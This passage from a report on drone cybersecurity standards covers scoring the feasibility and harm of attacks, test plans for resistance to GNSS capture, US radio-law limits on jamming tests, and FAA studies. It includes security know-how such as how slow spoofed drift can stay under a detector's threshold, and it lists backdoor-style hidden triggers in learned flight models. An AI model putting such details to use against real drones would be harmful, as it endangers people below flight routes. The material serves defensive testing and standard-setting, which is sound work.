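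ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, offers this method as one of three examples. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists its points, which are the same as those in ISO/IEC 18045 except that time has fewer steps, with 4 points for up to a month and then 17 for up to six months. A three-month attack scores 10 for time under ISO/IEC 18045 and 17 under the car standard. The finer scale of ISO/IEC 18045 is better for drones, because under the car standard an attack that takes five weeks scores 13 points more than one that takes four.

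| Total | Attack potential needed (ISO/IEC 18045) | Feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | Very low |

The labels are easy to confuse. An attack with 21 points needs "high" attack potential and has "low" feasibility. A standard for drones should use only one set of labels, and feasibility is the easier one to explain.

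Committees should also copy the points from the standards themselves, because papers can give different values. Both standards give 17 points for an attack that takes up to six months, but *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10, and *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) gives 4.

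The car standard's two other example methods are quicker but unsuitable for drones. Breier and Hou show that both rate the feasibility of every attack requiring physical access as very low, whatever the product. Sticking a device to a delivery drone on a doorstep would therefore count as almost infeasible.

### Scoring gradual GNSS capture

Suppose a committee scores gradual GNSS capture twice, once for the specialists who develop the attack and once for someone using their published tools and guide. The scores are illustrative.

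| Factor | Specialists | Someone with published tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 21 (low feasibility) | 12 (high feasibility) |

Both attackers need a suitable radio and have to track the drone, but the second doesn't need to do the research. Breier and Hou recommend scoring for the second attacker, because a car can stay in use for well over a decade and procedures spread in that time. In one of their examples, an electromagnetic pulse disrupts the check a car's computer makes on its software updates. For an attacker with a spare unit to work on, the total score falls from 27 to 11 once others have published the method, which raises the feasibility rating from very low to high.

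The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) has evaluators give one score for finding an attack and another for repeating it, then add the two. The total measures how difficult the complete attack is. But anyone who can repeat an attack can endanger the people under a delivery route, so a drone committee should use only the score for repeating it wherever a working procedure is public.

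A cleverer attack can lower the score in much the same way. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) replaces an attack on a car's lane-keeping system that needs confidential design data with one that an attacker can build from recorded network traffic. The new attack scores 13 points lower, which raises its feasibility from low to high.

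The committee should score each attack against a drone with no special defence. If it counted defences that good drones already have, an attack would look hard and might drop off the list, and manufacturers could then remove those defences.

#### What counts as a window of opportunity

The window of opportunity needs a new definition for drones. ISO/IEC counts how long the attacker needs access and how many samples of the product the attack uses up. Access for less than a day counts as easy, so ten minutes beside a flight path would score 1, even though the attacker has to track a moving drone throughout. For drones, the four levels could be:

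| Points | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Act from anywhere, at any time |
| 1 | Be somewhere along the route |
| 4 | Track the drone, or be in a particular place when it arrives |
| 10 | Stay within a few metres of a flying drone, or get into a guarded site |

ISO/IEC allows such changes, noting that the values may need adjusting to the type of technology. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has already published a version for a single type of product in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025).

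### How much harm, and to whom

A list based on feasibility alone would put jamming at the top for every drone, including one that sprays an empty field. The harm from a crash depends on the drone's energy, ½mv², and on who is underneath. If the drone hits anyone within an area A, and there are D people per square metre in the open, then

expected number of people hit = D × A

The figures below are illustrative and take A as 5 square metres.

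| Operation | Mass and impact speed | Energy | People in the open | Expected number hit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm spraying | 24 kg at 8 m/s | 770 joules | 1 per km² | 1 in 200,000 crashes | Moderate |
| Suburban delivery | 8 kg at 20 m/s | 1,600 joules | 200 per km² | 1 in 1,000 crashes | Major |
| Police response | 2 kg at 15 m/s | 225 joules | 10,000 per km² | 1 in 20 crashes | Severe |

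The police drone has the least energy but could still badly injure someone it hit on the head, and it often flies where people have gathered. People may also be relying on it to find a gunman or a missing child.

These averages describe random crashes, but an attacker can choose the moment. The committee should therefore rate the harm by the most crowded place the attack could send the drone. For a jammer, that place is somewhere under the route. A spoofer could send the drone anywhere its battery allows, so a sprayer working next to a school doesn't belong in the "moderate" row. A collision with a crewed aircraft counts as severe whatever the drone was doing.

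The car standard combines harm and feasibility in a matrix with risk values from 1 to 5. *SoK* (2024) applies this approach to attacks on vehicle cameras. According to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), three combinations have a risk value of 3: moderate harm with high feasibility, major harm with medium feasibility, and severe harm with low feasibility.

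If a committee decides to act at level 3 and above, farm drones need some protection against attacks with a feasibility score of up to 13, delivery drones up to 19 and police drones up to 24. Choosing level 3 is a judgement about how much risk the public should accept, which the committee cannot settle by calculation.

### Aviation's method and scores made for drones

Aviation has its own method, DO-356A, which RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish with identical text. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) accepts it and describes the steps. The manufacturer lists what needs protecting and the paths an attacker could take, then judges how difficult an attack would be and how badly it would affect safety. If the combined risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer adds protection and repeats the assessment.

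In *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a*, a security tester's guide, Lomas (2025) describes a protection score from 0 (none) to 30 (very high). It is based on the preparation an attack needs, the window of opportunity, and the skill and tools needed to carry it out. The analysis also assigns a security assurance level from 0 to 3. *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (Blecken, Hintze and God, 2024) explains that the manufacturer has to meet more security objectives at higher levels.

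Two features of EASA's method would suit drones. It rates the window of opportunity by when an attack works, from any time to only in specific flight modes, which is more useful than counting days of access. It also lets the acceptable risk vary with the type of aircraft. A threat with a major effect on safety may be unacceptable for a large aeroplane but acceptable for a large helicopter, which sets a precedent for giving a farm sprayer and a police drone different limits.

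A committee can't use DO-356A to produce the list of attack classes. It scores attack paths through one manufacturer's design, including its existing protections, so two manufacturers could end up with different lists. It also covers only intentional unauthorized electronic interaction, which excludes jamming, the easiest attack. A manufacturer could use it to analyse a drone's software and networks after the committee has set the list.

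Researchers have also made scores specifically for drones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) reviews 547 articles in depth and ranks attacks by likelihood and severity in seven phases of a drone's operation, from mission planning to emergencies. A committee could use these phases to fill in the flight-phase field of its entries. The likelihoods are less useful, because a published attack shows that the attack is possible but not how often anyone will try it.

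Dillon Pettit's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology scores the cyber risk of a particular small drone on a particular mission. According to Mobility Engineering's *Cyber Risk Assessment and Scoring Model for Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, the score should let organisations compare drone models before they buy. That would help a police department choose between two drones, but a committee deciding which attacks to require protection against needs to compare attacks.

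### A rule with three results

The committee can now apply the same rule to every class by scoring the easiest version of the attack. It uses the follower's score if a working procedure is public and the first attacker's score if not. If that score is above the limit for the operation, the result is "watch", meaning the standard contains no test for that attack yet, but the committee keeps following the evidence.

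If the total is within the limit, the committee asks whether landing would be enough. It is if the drone can still reach a safe place and landing doesn't give the attacker what they want. The result is then "safe end", which requires the drone to notice the problem and come down without hurting anyone. Otherwise the result is "protect", which requires the drone to reject the false input or keep flying safely without the function under attack.

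As an exception, if one successful attack could bring down many drones over people, the result is at least "safe end", however hard the attack is. ASTM's practice for small aeroplanes also starts from harm. It requires manufacturers to address threats that could cause hazardous or catastrophic failures, according to iTeh Standards' *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions*.

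The table lists points for time, expertise, knowledge, window and equipment, in that order. All the scores are illustrative, and a committee would need to replace them with its own.

| Attack class | Points | Farm spraying (limit 13) | Suburban delivery (limit 19) | Police response (limit 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS jamming | 0+0+0+1+0 = 1 | Safe end | Protect | Protect |
| Crude false GNSS position | 1+3+0+1+4 = 9 | Safe end | Protect | Protect |
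| Gradual GNSS capture | 1+3+0+4+4 = 12 | Safe end | Protect | Protect |
| Several synchronised GNSS transmitters | 4+6+0+4+7 = 21 | Watch | Watch | Protect |
| Sound or vibration on motion sensors | 4+6+0+10+4 = 24 | Watch | Watch | Protect |
| Electromagnetic injection into sensor wiring | 4+6+0+10+7 = 27 | Watch | Watch | Watch |
| Moving pattern projected on the ground | 1+3+0+4+4 = 12 | Safe end | Protect | Protect |
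| Command-link jamming | 0+0+0+1+0 = 1 | Safe end | Safe end | Protect |
| Command-link takeover or replay | 1+3+0+4+0 = 8 | Protect | Protect | Protect |
| False aircraft | 1+3+0+1+4 = 9 | Safe end | Safe end | Protect |
| Hidden aircraft | 0+3+0+4+4 = 11 | Safe end | Protect | Protect |
| Compromised traffic service | 4+6+3+0+0 = 13 | Safe end | Safe end | Protect |
| Altered or outdated update | 4+3+0+4+0 = 11 | Protect | Protect | Protect |
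| Malicious update with a genuine signature | 17+6+7+10+0 = 40 | Watch | Safe end (exception) | Safe end (exception) |
| Patterns and signs at landing places | 1+3+0+4+0 = 8 | Safe end | Protect | Protect |
| Patterns that mislead a drone following a person | 1+3+0+1+0 = 5 | Function not used | Function not used | Protect |
| Lights that create false obstacles | 1+3+0+4+4 = 12 | Safe end | Safe end | Protect |
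| Inputs computed to mislead a learned flight policy | 10+6+3+4+4 = 27 | Watch | Watch | Watch |
| Hidden triggers in a learned model | 10+6+7+10+0 = 33 | Watch | Watch | Watch |

False Remote ID reports share the row for false aircraft, and spoofing one member of a swarm shares the row for gradual GNSS capture.

A jammed farm drone can descend into the field, but a delivery drone over houses has to reach a prepared site without GNSS. Landing-pattern attacks are rated "protect" for delivery drones because every safe way to end a flight depends on choosing a safe place to land. Takeovers and altered updates are rated "protect" even for farm drones, because an attacker who controls a drone's commands or software can also prevent it from landing.

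Landing is rarely an adequate response to an attack on a police drone, because a suspect who can make the drone leave has already succeeded. The last column therefore lists "protect" for a false aircraft.

The scores can also change with the operation. If a delivery drone lands where a stranger could attach a vibrating device, the window score for the motion-sensor attack falls from 10 to 4 and the total from 24 to 18. The new total is within the delivery limit, so the result becomes "protect".

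Gradual capture stays on the list of attacks drones must withstand, even though jamming is at least as easy on all five factors. Breier and Hou offer a good test for such cases: an easier attack makes a harder one irrelevant only if it can cause all the same harm. Gradual capture can take a drone to a roof the attacker chooses, which jamming can't do. Even when the harm is the same, the harder attack becomes relevant again once manufacturers have protected drones against the easier one.

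### Objections to the scores

#### Different raters, different totals

Breier and Hou cite industry critics, Greiner and others, who report that the method gives inconsistent and often unrealistic results. In particular, the critics say that analysts differ widely in how they understand the window of opportunity.

In the GNSS example, a rater who used ISO/IEC's own definition would give the specialists 1 point for the window instead of 4. If the rater also treated the drone's design as public, because anyone can buy one and take it apart, the total would fall from 21 to 15. The delivery limit of 19 lies between those totals, so two careful raters could disagree about whether to require protection against the specialists.

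Written definitions with drone examples would remove some of this disagreement. Two groups should also score each class independently and publish their points for every factor, so that a manufacturer can challenge a particular number rather than the whole result.

#### Points without measurements behind them

ISO/IEC states that the values are "not mathematically proven". Nothing shows that needing an expert makes an attack exactly twice as hard as needing a proficient person, or that difficulties should add up at all. An attack with a total of 12 isn't necessarily twice as likely as one with 24. The committee should use the totals only to rank attacks and compare them with a limit, and never multiply them by harm to calculate an expected number of injuries.

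The usual score also leaves out whether anyone would notice the attack. Ud din and Ahmed compared their attack with several cruder ones. Monitoring systems raised alarms during at most 2.4% of the attack period for theirs, compared with 66% to 100% for the cruder ones. The car standard's method still gave their attack and four others the same risk value. A drone committee can address this by making the test require a safe outcome whether or not the drone raises an alarm.

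#### Easy attacks in combination

ISO/IEC warns that weaknesses that look hard to exploit separately may be easier to exploit in combination. For example, an attacker who jams a delivery drone's command link while capturing its GNSS receiver prevents the "safe end" that the table lists as acceptable for link jamming alone.

The combination is hardly more difficult than the capture alone. Taking the higher score for each factor gives 1+3+0+4+4, which is still 12. A committee that treated the two attacks as independent and multiplied their probabilities would wrongly conclude that the combination was rare.

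DO-356A handles this better because it requires the analyst to assess every route through the system. A drone committee can't do that for every possible design, but it can examine pairs of attacks that one person could carry out with similar equipment. For each pair, it should ask whether one attack removes something the required response to the other depends on.

#### Attackers with unusual motives or access

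ISO/IEC considers motivation hard to turn into a probability, except when it is extremely high or low. A stalker who wants to bring down one particular drone may spend months on an attack that no other attacker would attempt, and nobody could have predicted it from records of past incidents.

Access can change the score just as much. The malicious update scores 40 for an outsider who must break into the manufacturer. For an employee who already has the signing key, it might score 1+6+0+0+0 = 7, and a government that can give the manufacturer orders may find it just as easy. The exception for attacks on many drones covers this case, so nobody has to guess how likely it is. It does not cover the stalker, who may be just as determined but whose attack endangers few people.

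#### Is a consistent ranking enough?

Defenders of the method can accept most of this and still argue that a committee only needs a consistent order. Röttgermann and colleagues provide some support for this argument by comparing attack potential with HEAVENS, another car-industry scale, which gives each factor 0 to 3 points and leaves out time. The two methods agreed on the band for 189 of the 256 possible combinations of the other four factors and never differed by more than one band.

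This suggests that the exact points matter less than critics fear. But the comparison didn't test the effect of disagreement between raters, because both methods used the same ratings. It also somewhat favored this conclusion, since the researchers calculated the missing time score from the other four factors, even though an attack can need little equipment and still take a year.

A better check is to raise or lower every total in the table by 3 points, a reasonable error, and see which decisions change. For suburban delivery, only the decision on synchronised GNSS transmitters would change. Three decisions would change for police response and six for farm spraying. The ranking is therefore good enough to settle most of the delivery list, but the committee should not decide the farm list on points alone.

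Cost is a sensible tie-breaker for those six farm cases. Refusing an altered update adds no weight and costs very little, so the committee can require it of every farm drone, even if one group of raters scores the attack at 14. An extra sensor for detecting hidden aircraft costs more, so before requiring one, the committee should find out how often crewed aircraft fly low over the fields.

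## Testing whether a drone withstands a required attack class

Once a committee requires suburban delivery drones to withstand gradual GNSS capture, a laboratory has to test whether a particular model does. It can't spoof the drone over a town, because a failure could injure people and the false signals could mislead other receivers nearby. It therefore has to combine several kinds of test, none of which reproduces the whole attack.

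### From simulation to an independent red team

*A Testing Framework for E2E Zero Trust, Secure, Resilient, and Safe Autonomous*, a white paper from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, sets out a sensible order for testing. The centre tests single components, then the complete software in a simulator, then the real computers connected to that simulator (hardware in the loop). Drones fly only after these tests, first indoors, then in a netted outdoor cage and finally in the open, with a safety pilot ready to take over. For attacks on receivers, a laboratory also needs a stage that uses real radio signals and keeps them from escaping.

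| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the filter, planner and failsafes respond to thousands of attacks | Whether the real receiver would accept the false signal |
| Hardware in the loop | Whether the real computers respond correctly, with real delays | Whether the simulated wind, camera images and airframe are accurate |
| Cable injection | How the real receiver responds to an exactly known signal | Whether the antenna helps |
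| Shielded chamber | How the whole drone responds, including its antennas and wiring | Whether it can fly a long diversion |
| Controlled flight | Whether backup navigation works in real wind and light | How often rare failures happen |
| Independent red team | Weaknesses that the test's authors overlooked | That no weaknesses remain |

Simulation is the only stage fast enough to try tens of thousands of attacks, but it can leave out details that matter. In the centre's simulator, messages pass between components instantly. Suppose the real drone is flying at 10 metres per second, and each satellite fix reaches the autopilot a twentieth of a second late. If the filter doesn't allow for the delay, the fix is half a metre behind the predicted position. A spoofed drift of half a metre per second produced a discrepancy of the same size in the simplified filter. A detector tuned in simulation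 might therefore raise an alarm on every flight.

Cable injection feeds an attack straight into the receiver's antenna socket. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) kept all the jamming and spoofing signals inside cables at its 2025 test event, according to the DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Resilient Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Research and Development Update* (2026). The department has also published software and example files for generating test signals, so two laboratories can feed a receiver the same attack. But a cable bypasses the antenna, so if a drone protects itself by sensing where signals come from, the laboratory has to test it in a chamber with transmitters around it.

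A laboratory can also test a flying drone without transmitting anything. In the Abu Dhabi centre's indoor flight laboratory, motion-capture cameras supply coordinates in place of GPS. Adding a slowly growing error to those coordinates would have the same effect as a successful capture. Outdoors, software on the drone could add the same error to genuine satellite fixes. This method tests the filter, the backup navigation and the failsafes but not the receiver, so the laboratory has to use a cabled test to establish what the receiver would have reported, including its quality figures.

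The red team should be people who designed neither the drone nor the test, and whose job is to find a working attack within the attacker budget.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a drone fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

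(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The bound is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Bounding the failure rate at 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and bounding it at 0.1% takes 2,995.

If a trial consists of a ten-minute attack and five minutes of recovery, 299 trials take about 75 hours and 2,995 take a month of continuous running. Few laboratories could run that many trials in flight.

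If the drone fails even one of the 299 trials, the results no longer support the 1% limit. A laboratory that wants to allow one failure needs 473 trials to support the same limit, and it must choose that number in advance so that it can't keep adding trials until the result looks good enough. The trials must also vary in uncontrolled conditions, such as gusts and satellite positions, because 299 trials in still air under the same satellites provide evidence closer to that of a single trial.

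### Why random trials fail against an attacker

Suppose a drone always fails when the drift rate is within a narrow band, and this band makes up 0.1% of the attacks a laboratory might draw at random. With 299 random attacks, the laboratory has a 74% chance of missing the band and passing the drone. An attacker who buys the same model and finds the band can bring the drone down every time.

The laboratory therefore has to separate what the attacker chooses from what is left to chance. It should first search for the worst attacks within the budget, then run the 299 trials on each, varying only the wind, sensor noise and satellite positions. Runs from the search must not count toward the 299, because a chance gust may have made an attack look worse than it is.

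#### Attacks designed to beat the defence

An adaptive attack can defeat a detector that does well against ordinary attacks. The running-total detector described earlier catches a drift of half a metre per second, so a laboratory that tested only this rate would judge it effective. But a red team that knows the detector's allowance of 1.1 per fix would choose a drift of 0.3 metres per second, which raises the average squared discrepancy only to about 1.08, below the allowance. The total then tends to fall back to zero, while the drone moves 30 metres off course in 100 seconds and 180 metres in ten minutes.

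The example entry assumes an attacker who knows the drone's defences, so the manufacturer should give the red team the design, the detector's thresholds and the software. Otherwise the laboratory would have to repeat the test after any leak.

#### Searching for the worst case

A red team can't find every weakness by hand. Yao and colleagues automated the search for weaknesses in drone swarms. Their later program tries a short and a long spoofing attack on one drone and checks how a neighbouring drone avoids an obstacle each time. If the neighbour passes on the left in one case and on the right in the other, some duration in between probably sends it into the obstacle. The program keeps halving the range between the two durations until it finds one that causes a collision.

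Their earlier program used a different search and found no way to cause a collision in swarms running one of the two algorithms. The later program found a way in an average of 86.5% of missions with that same algorithm. A laboratory that stopped after the first search would have called the algorithm safe.

A laboratory can test how well a red team searches for weaknesses by giving it a version of the drone with a secretly planted flaw, such as a detector that ignores drift toward the north-east. If the team misses the flaw, its failure to find anything in the real version is only weak evidence that the drone withstands the attack class.

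The laboratory should also record which parts of the attacker budget it has covered. Ten drift rates, eight directions, five signal strengths, two ways of producing the signal, and the command link jammed or not make 1,600 combinations, which would take 400 hours to test at 15 minutes each. It is better to simulate them all and test the worst ones on real hardware. This grid omits attacks that change drift rate partway through, so the red team should be free to try attacks outside it.

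### What US law allows

Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids willful or malicious interference with authorised radio communications, which has made companies unsure whether they may jam even their own drones. On 2 July 2026, two offices of the FCC tried to reduce this doubt in *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to the Testing* (2026). They reasoned that interference means "unwanted energy", and that energy a licensee transmits to disrupt its own stations is not unwanted.

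The ruling applies only if the jamming is solely for testing counter-drone equipment, or immunity to it, for federal, state, local, tribal or territorial use. A single company must hold an experimental licence, control and operate both the jammer and the equipment it jams, and cause no harmful interference to any authorised or federal station. The offices added that their interpretation does not relate to GNSS jamming.

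| Test | Drone made for police | Drone made for parcel delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Any radio attack fully contained in a shielded chamber | No experimental licence needed | No experimental licence needed |
| Jamming the command link outdoors | Possible under the ruling, with a licence | Probably not covered |
| Jamming or spoofing GNSS outdoors | Not covered | Not covered |

A delivery drone manufacturer could argue that only the jammer has to be meant for government use, since the ruling elsewhere refers to "signal jammers intended for federal or SLTT use". The argument is risky because the word "solely" counts against a test done to sell delivery drones. A company that sells one model to both police departments and shops should ask the FCC before testing.

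Under the single-operator requirement, an independent laboratory would have to fly the drone as well as run the jammer. The requirement also rules out jamming a drone's link to a public mobile network, because the phone company controls the base stations. The FCC suggests testing where a block of spectrum has no current licensee, and names one such block around Bennettsville, South Carolina. The laboratory would then need its own base station and a drone whose radio works on those frequencies.

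The reasoning could hardly apply to GNSS anyway, because a tester doesn't control the GPS satellites, which the US government operates, and other people nearby are using the same signals.

#### Can another licence or a federal contract help?

The ordinary licences are of limited use for this testing. Under the eCFR's *Experimental Radio Service*, the government's online copy of the FCC's rules on experimental licences, a manufacturer or university can get one licence for a whole program of experiments, but it does not cover certain restricted frequencies, including the main GPS band. Laboratories that certify radio equipment have a separate licence, but the FCC's *Scope of testing activities* (2021) says that this licence does not authorise immunity testing.

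A manufacturer may also be able to test under a federal contract. The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations* (2026) confirms that section 333 does not bind the federal government, and that contractors acting for an agency with counter-drone authority can share its immunity. This helps a manufacturer only if such an agency wants the test. Federal tests that disrupt GPS also go through lengthy coordination involving the FAA and the Defense Department, according to the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *GPS Service Interruptions*.

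Even the permission for command-link tests may not last. In August 2026, CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC to set aside or clarify the ruling. CTIA cites a federal appeals court decision under which section 333 also covers interference with one's own communications, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). If CTIA is right, the ruling's main argument fails. A manufacturer should check the petition's status before booking a test site.

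The chamber is therefore the safest place for radio tests in the United States. An ordinary warehouse is unsuitable because its walls let signals out. A federal agency needs a separate authorisation for each device at each site even to repeat genuine GPS signals indoors, according to NTIA's *Use of Fixed Devices That Re-Radiate Signals* (2014).

### Testing outdoors in Norway

A manufacturer can apply to fly its drone through real GNSS interference at Jammertest, a week-long event held every September on the Arctic island of Andøya. Norwegian authorities transmit jamming and spoofing signals there, and the island's mountains shield the mainland from them. The 2025 event drew 360 people from 120 organisations, who tested equipment on drones, helicopters, road vehicles and ships, according to ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*.

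*Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the organisers, describes four test areas. One has high-power jamming and the most precise spoofing. Another has small jammers of the kind sold online, some carried by drones. The others are a road for convoys and a working airport where fixed-wing drones fly instrument approaches while the organisers jam GNSS.

To test resistance to gradual capture, a manufacturer should look for what the organisers call coherent spoofing, in which the false signals seem to continue the genuine ones. The organisers' stationary spoofer can produce such signals because it takes its timing from an atomic clock and from satellite signals received at a distant, undisturbed antenna. The mobile spoofer they used until 2024 was not synchronised with GNSS time. A drone that resisted only the mobile spoofer would have shown that it can reject a crude false position, which is a different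 attack class from gradual capture.

Even the stationary spoofer may be less of a threat than a determined attacker. It transmits to everyone in the area, so its signals can't follow one participant's drone. But participants may request new tests, so a manufacturer could ask for one in which the signals do follow its drone.

Jammertest's organisers publish their test catalogue and a log of what they transmitted, so a manufacturer can match its flight records to the signals. They don't collect information about participants' weaknesses. They would like survival at Jammertest to be "a main selling point" and see the event as an alternative to strict regulation. That alternative works only if buyers can learn how each product did. Defense Advancement's *UAV Flight Control Demonstrates Resilience Under Electronic Warfare at Jammertest 2025* announces that UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía successfully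 tested its drone flight control there. To judge such a claim, a buyer would need to ask which catalogue tests the drone flew, how far it strayed and which software it was running.

u-blox's *Jammertest 2026*, a page by a receiver manufacturer, says that "Laboratory simulations have limits; the real world doesn't." As a test, the real world does have limits. One week on a remote island offers few of the tall buildings whose reflections confuse receivers in cities, and nobody can repeat the same gust 299 times. Jammertest is best used to check that the laboratory's results hold outdoors.

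Few comparable events exist for drones. DHS planned its 2024 outdoor event mainly for fixed infrastructure, with some ground vehicles, according to the RNT Foundation's *DHS Invites Critical Infrastructure to Fall 2024 Spoof-fest* (2023). In Europe, the air traffic management organisation EUROCONTROL (2023) has published guidelines on a process for civil and military interference tests, so a manufacturer could also approach other national authorities.

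### A test plan for gradual GNSS capture

The plan below is for a delivery drone in cruise. It uses the limits in the example entry, except that it raises the fastest drift from 0.5 to 2 metres per second, because Jung and colleagues' simulated attack passed PX4's check at slightly more than 1 metre per second. All the plan's numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Drone | A production model with the settings customers use; the laboratory records the software version |
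| Attack | False signals, generated or rebroadcast, up to ten times as strong as genuine ones; drift in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, at a steady or changing rate, for up to ten minutes; with or without jamming of the command link |
| Hazard | The drone strays more than 30 metres from its planned or diversion route, or lands outside a prepared site |
| Required safe outcome | The drone reaches a prepared site up to 1 kilometre away without GNSS, or finishes its delivery |
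| After the attack | The same hazard limit applies for five minutes after the false signals stop |
| Failure limit | At most 1 in 100 for every attack within the budget |
| False-alarm limit | At most one diversion per 1,000 flights without an attack |

The laboratory then works through five steps.

| Step | What the laboratory does | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. False alarms | Runs the detector on sensor records from 2,995 ordinary flights, including flights near tall buildings | No diversion |
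| 2. Search | Gives a red team the full design and four weeks to find the five worst attacks, using simulation and the test rig | The team also finds a planted flaw |
| 3. Cable trials | Connects the real receiver and autopilot to a flight simulator and runs 299 fresh trials of each attack | No hazard in 1,495 trials |
| 4. Chamber | Repeats each attack ten times on the whole drone | The receiver accepts or rejects the signals as it did by cable |
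| 5. Flight | Flies 30 times over empty ground, with a safety pilot, while software adds the false drift to the drone's position | No hazard, and no larger errors than the simulator predicted |

Recorded flights are good enough for the first step because the detector has no effect on a flight until it raises an alarm. The laboratory can replay the records through each new version of the detector.

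The search matters because the worst drift rate is hard to guess. At 2 metres per second, a drone that follows the false position is 30 metres off course in 15 seconds, but a drift that fast is fairly easy to detect. A drift below 0.05 metres per second can't move the drone 30 metres in ten minutes. The most dangerous rate is probably between these, and it depends on the detector.

The cable trials take about 374 hours, or four days with four rigs running continuously. The 30 flights check the simulator. If the real drone's camera navigation drifts twice as fast as the simulated drone's, the laboratory has to correct the simulator and run the cable trials again. The flights can't replace the cable trials, because 30 flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

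A manufacturer could fairly complain that the plan is too harsh. A drone with a 0.1% failure rate against each of the five attacks, a tenth of the limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through all 1,495 trials without a failure. Running 473 trials of each attack and allowing one failure per attack would keep the same 1% limit and raise that drone's chance of passing to about 65%. The extra trials would take a little over two days with four rigs.

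If the drone fails, the manufacturer can change it and try again, but the red team must then repeat its search for attacks, because a fix for the ones it found may leave others or create new ones.

### How a passing result can mislead

The most common mistake is to test only known attacks. Testing too few cases can also make a defence against a standard attack look better than it is. In *SMU-DDI Cyber Autonomy Range*, Young, Bigham and colleagues (2022) gave an image classifier three attacked images that software had tried to clean. The classifier recognised the fire truck but got the other two wrong, so a laboratory that tested only the fire truck would have approved the defence.

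Manufacturers can also tune a drone to the test. Public catalogues and shared signal files make this easier, but they are worth having because they let laboratories compare results. A laboratory can use the public attacks for comparison and pass or fail the drone on new ones drawn for each drone. A drone that strays 5 metres under the public attacks and 28 metres under the new ones has passed, but the laboratory should suspect tuning and search further. The same concern applies to the IEEE's planned P1952 standard for navigation equipment, because the DHS Science and Technology Directorate describes the standard's test plans as a way for industry to assess itself.

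A test report that gives only the share of attacks detected leaves out the disruption caused by false alarms. Suppose an operator has 200 drones that each make ten deliveries a day. If false alarms divert one flight in 1,000, the operator has two needless diversions a day to deal with. At one in 100 it has 20, and it will soon want the detector made less sensitive. If that change is made, the drones in service will no longer have the settings that passed the test.

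Software updates can unintentionally have the same effect. An engineer who loosens the filter's check to fix a landing problem may also let a faster drift through. After any change to navigation, perception or failsafes, the laboratory should replay the ordinary flights, give the red team a few days with the new version, and repeat the cable trials for the worst attacks. With four rigs, 299 trials of one attack take about 19 hours. Other updates need at least a short automatic run, because a change to the camera software can slow the computer enough to delay the satellite fixes.

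## Tracking which attacks are feasible and how that changes

A drone that passes its tests has withstood only attacks that were within a particular budget at the time. Other attacks can later become cheap enough to fit that budget without the committee hearing about it. The committee therefore needs a standing study, in which a small permanent team follows the evidence on every attack class and keeps each class's feasibility score current. The FAA has already funded research of this kind, and its experience shows where such a study can stall.

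### What the FAA's own studies produced

The first project, A38, ended with ASSURE's *UAS Cyber Security and Safety Literature Review* (2022). The team reviewed nearly 550 articles from the previous ten years and identified 41 threats to drones under 55 pounds. It then rated the likelihood of each threat in each phase of a flight, using the bands the FAA applies to safety hazards. "Remote", for example, means less than once in 100,000 flight hours but at least once in 10 million.

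Those bands suit engine failures, which operators can count. An article about an attack doesn't include a count of flights, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. By the 3/n rule used for test trials, someone would have to observe about 300,000 flight hours without an attack to show that it happens less than once in 100,000 hours, and would have to be sure of noticing one. ASSURE called its ratings preliminary and left follow-on projects to assess how easy the attacks are to carry out.

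A58 was one of those projects. The FAA's *Illustrate the Need for UAS Cybersecurity Oversight & Risk Management*, a set of slides from the project's start in 2022, lists penetration tests, attacks on sensors and flight tests. The team was to report the results of a "table-top simulation or live-test event". But ASSURE states in its final report of February 2025 that the planned testing "had to be altered due to legal rulings within the approval process". It does not name the rulings there.

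The FAA instead received the catalogue of 20 attack types, compiled largely from other people's research, and an appendix of presentations with scenario summaries and lessons learned. The plan allowed for a table-top exercise, so the scenarios may have been run without anyone attacking a drone. A committee should ask the FAA for the appendix and check whether each scenario used real equipment. Until then, it shouldn't raise the evidence level of any attack on the basis of A58.

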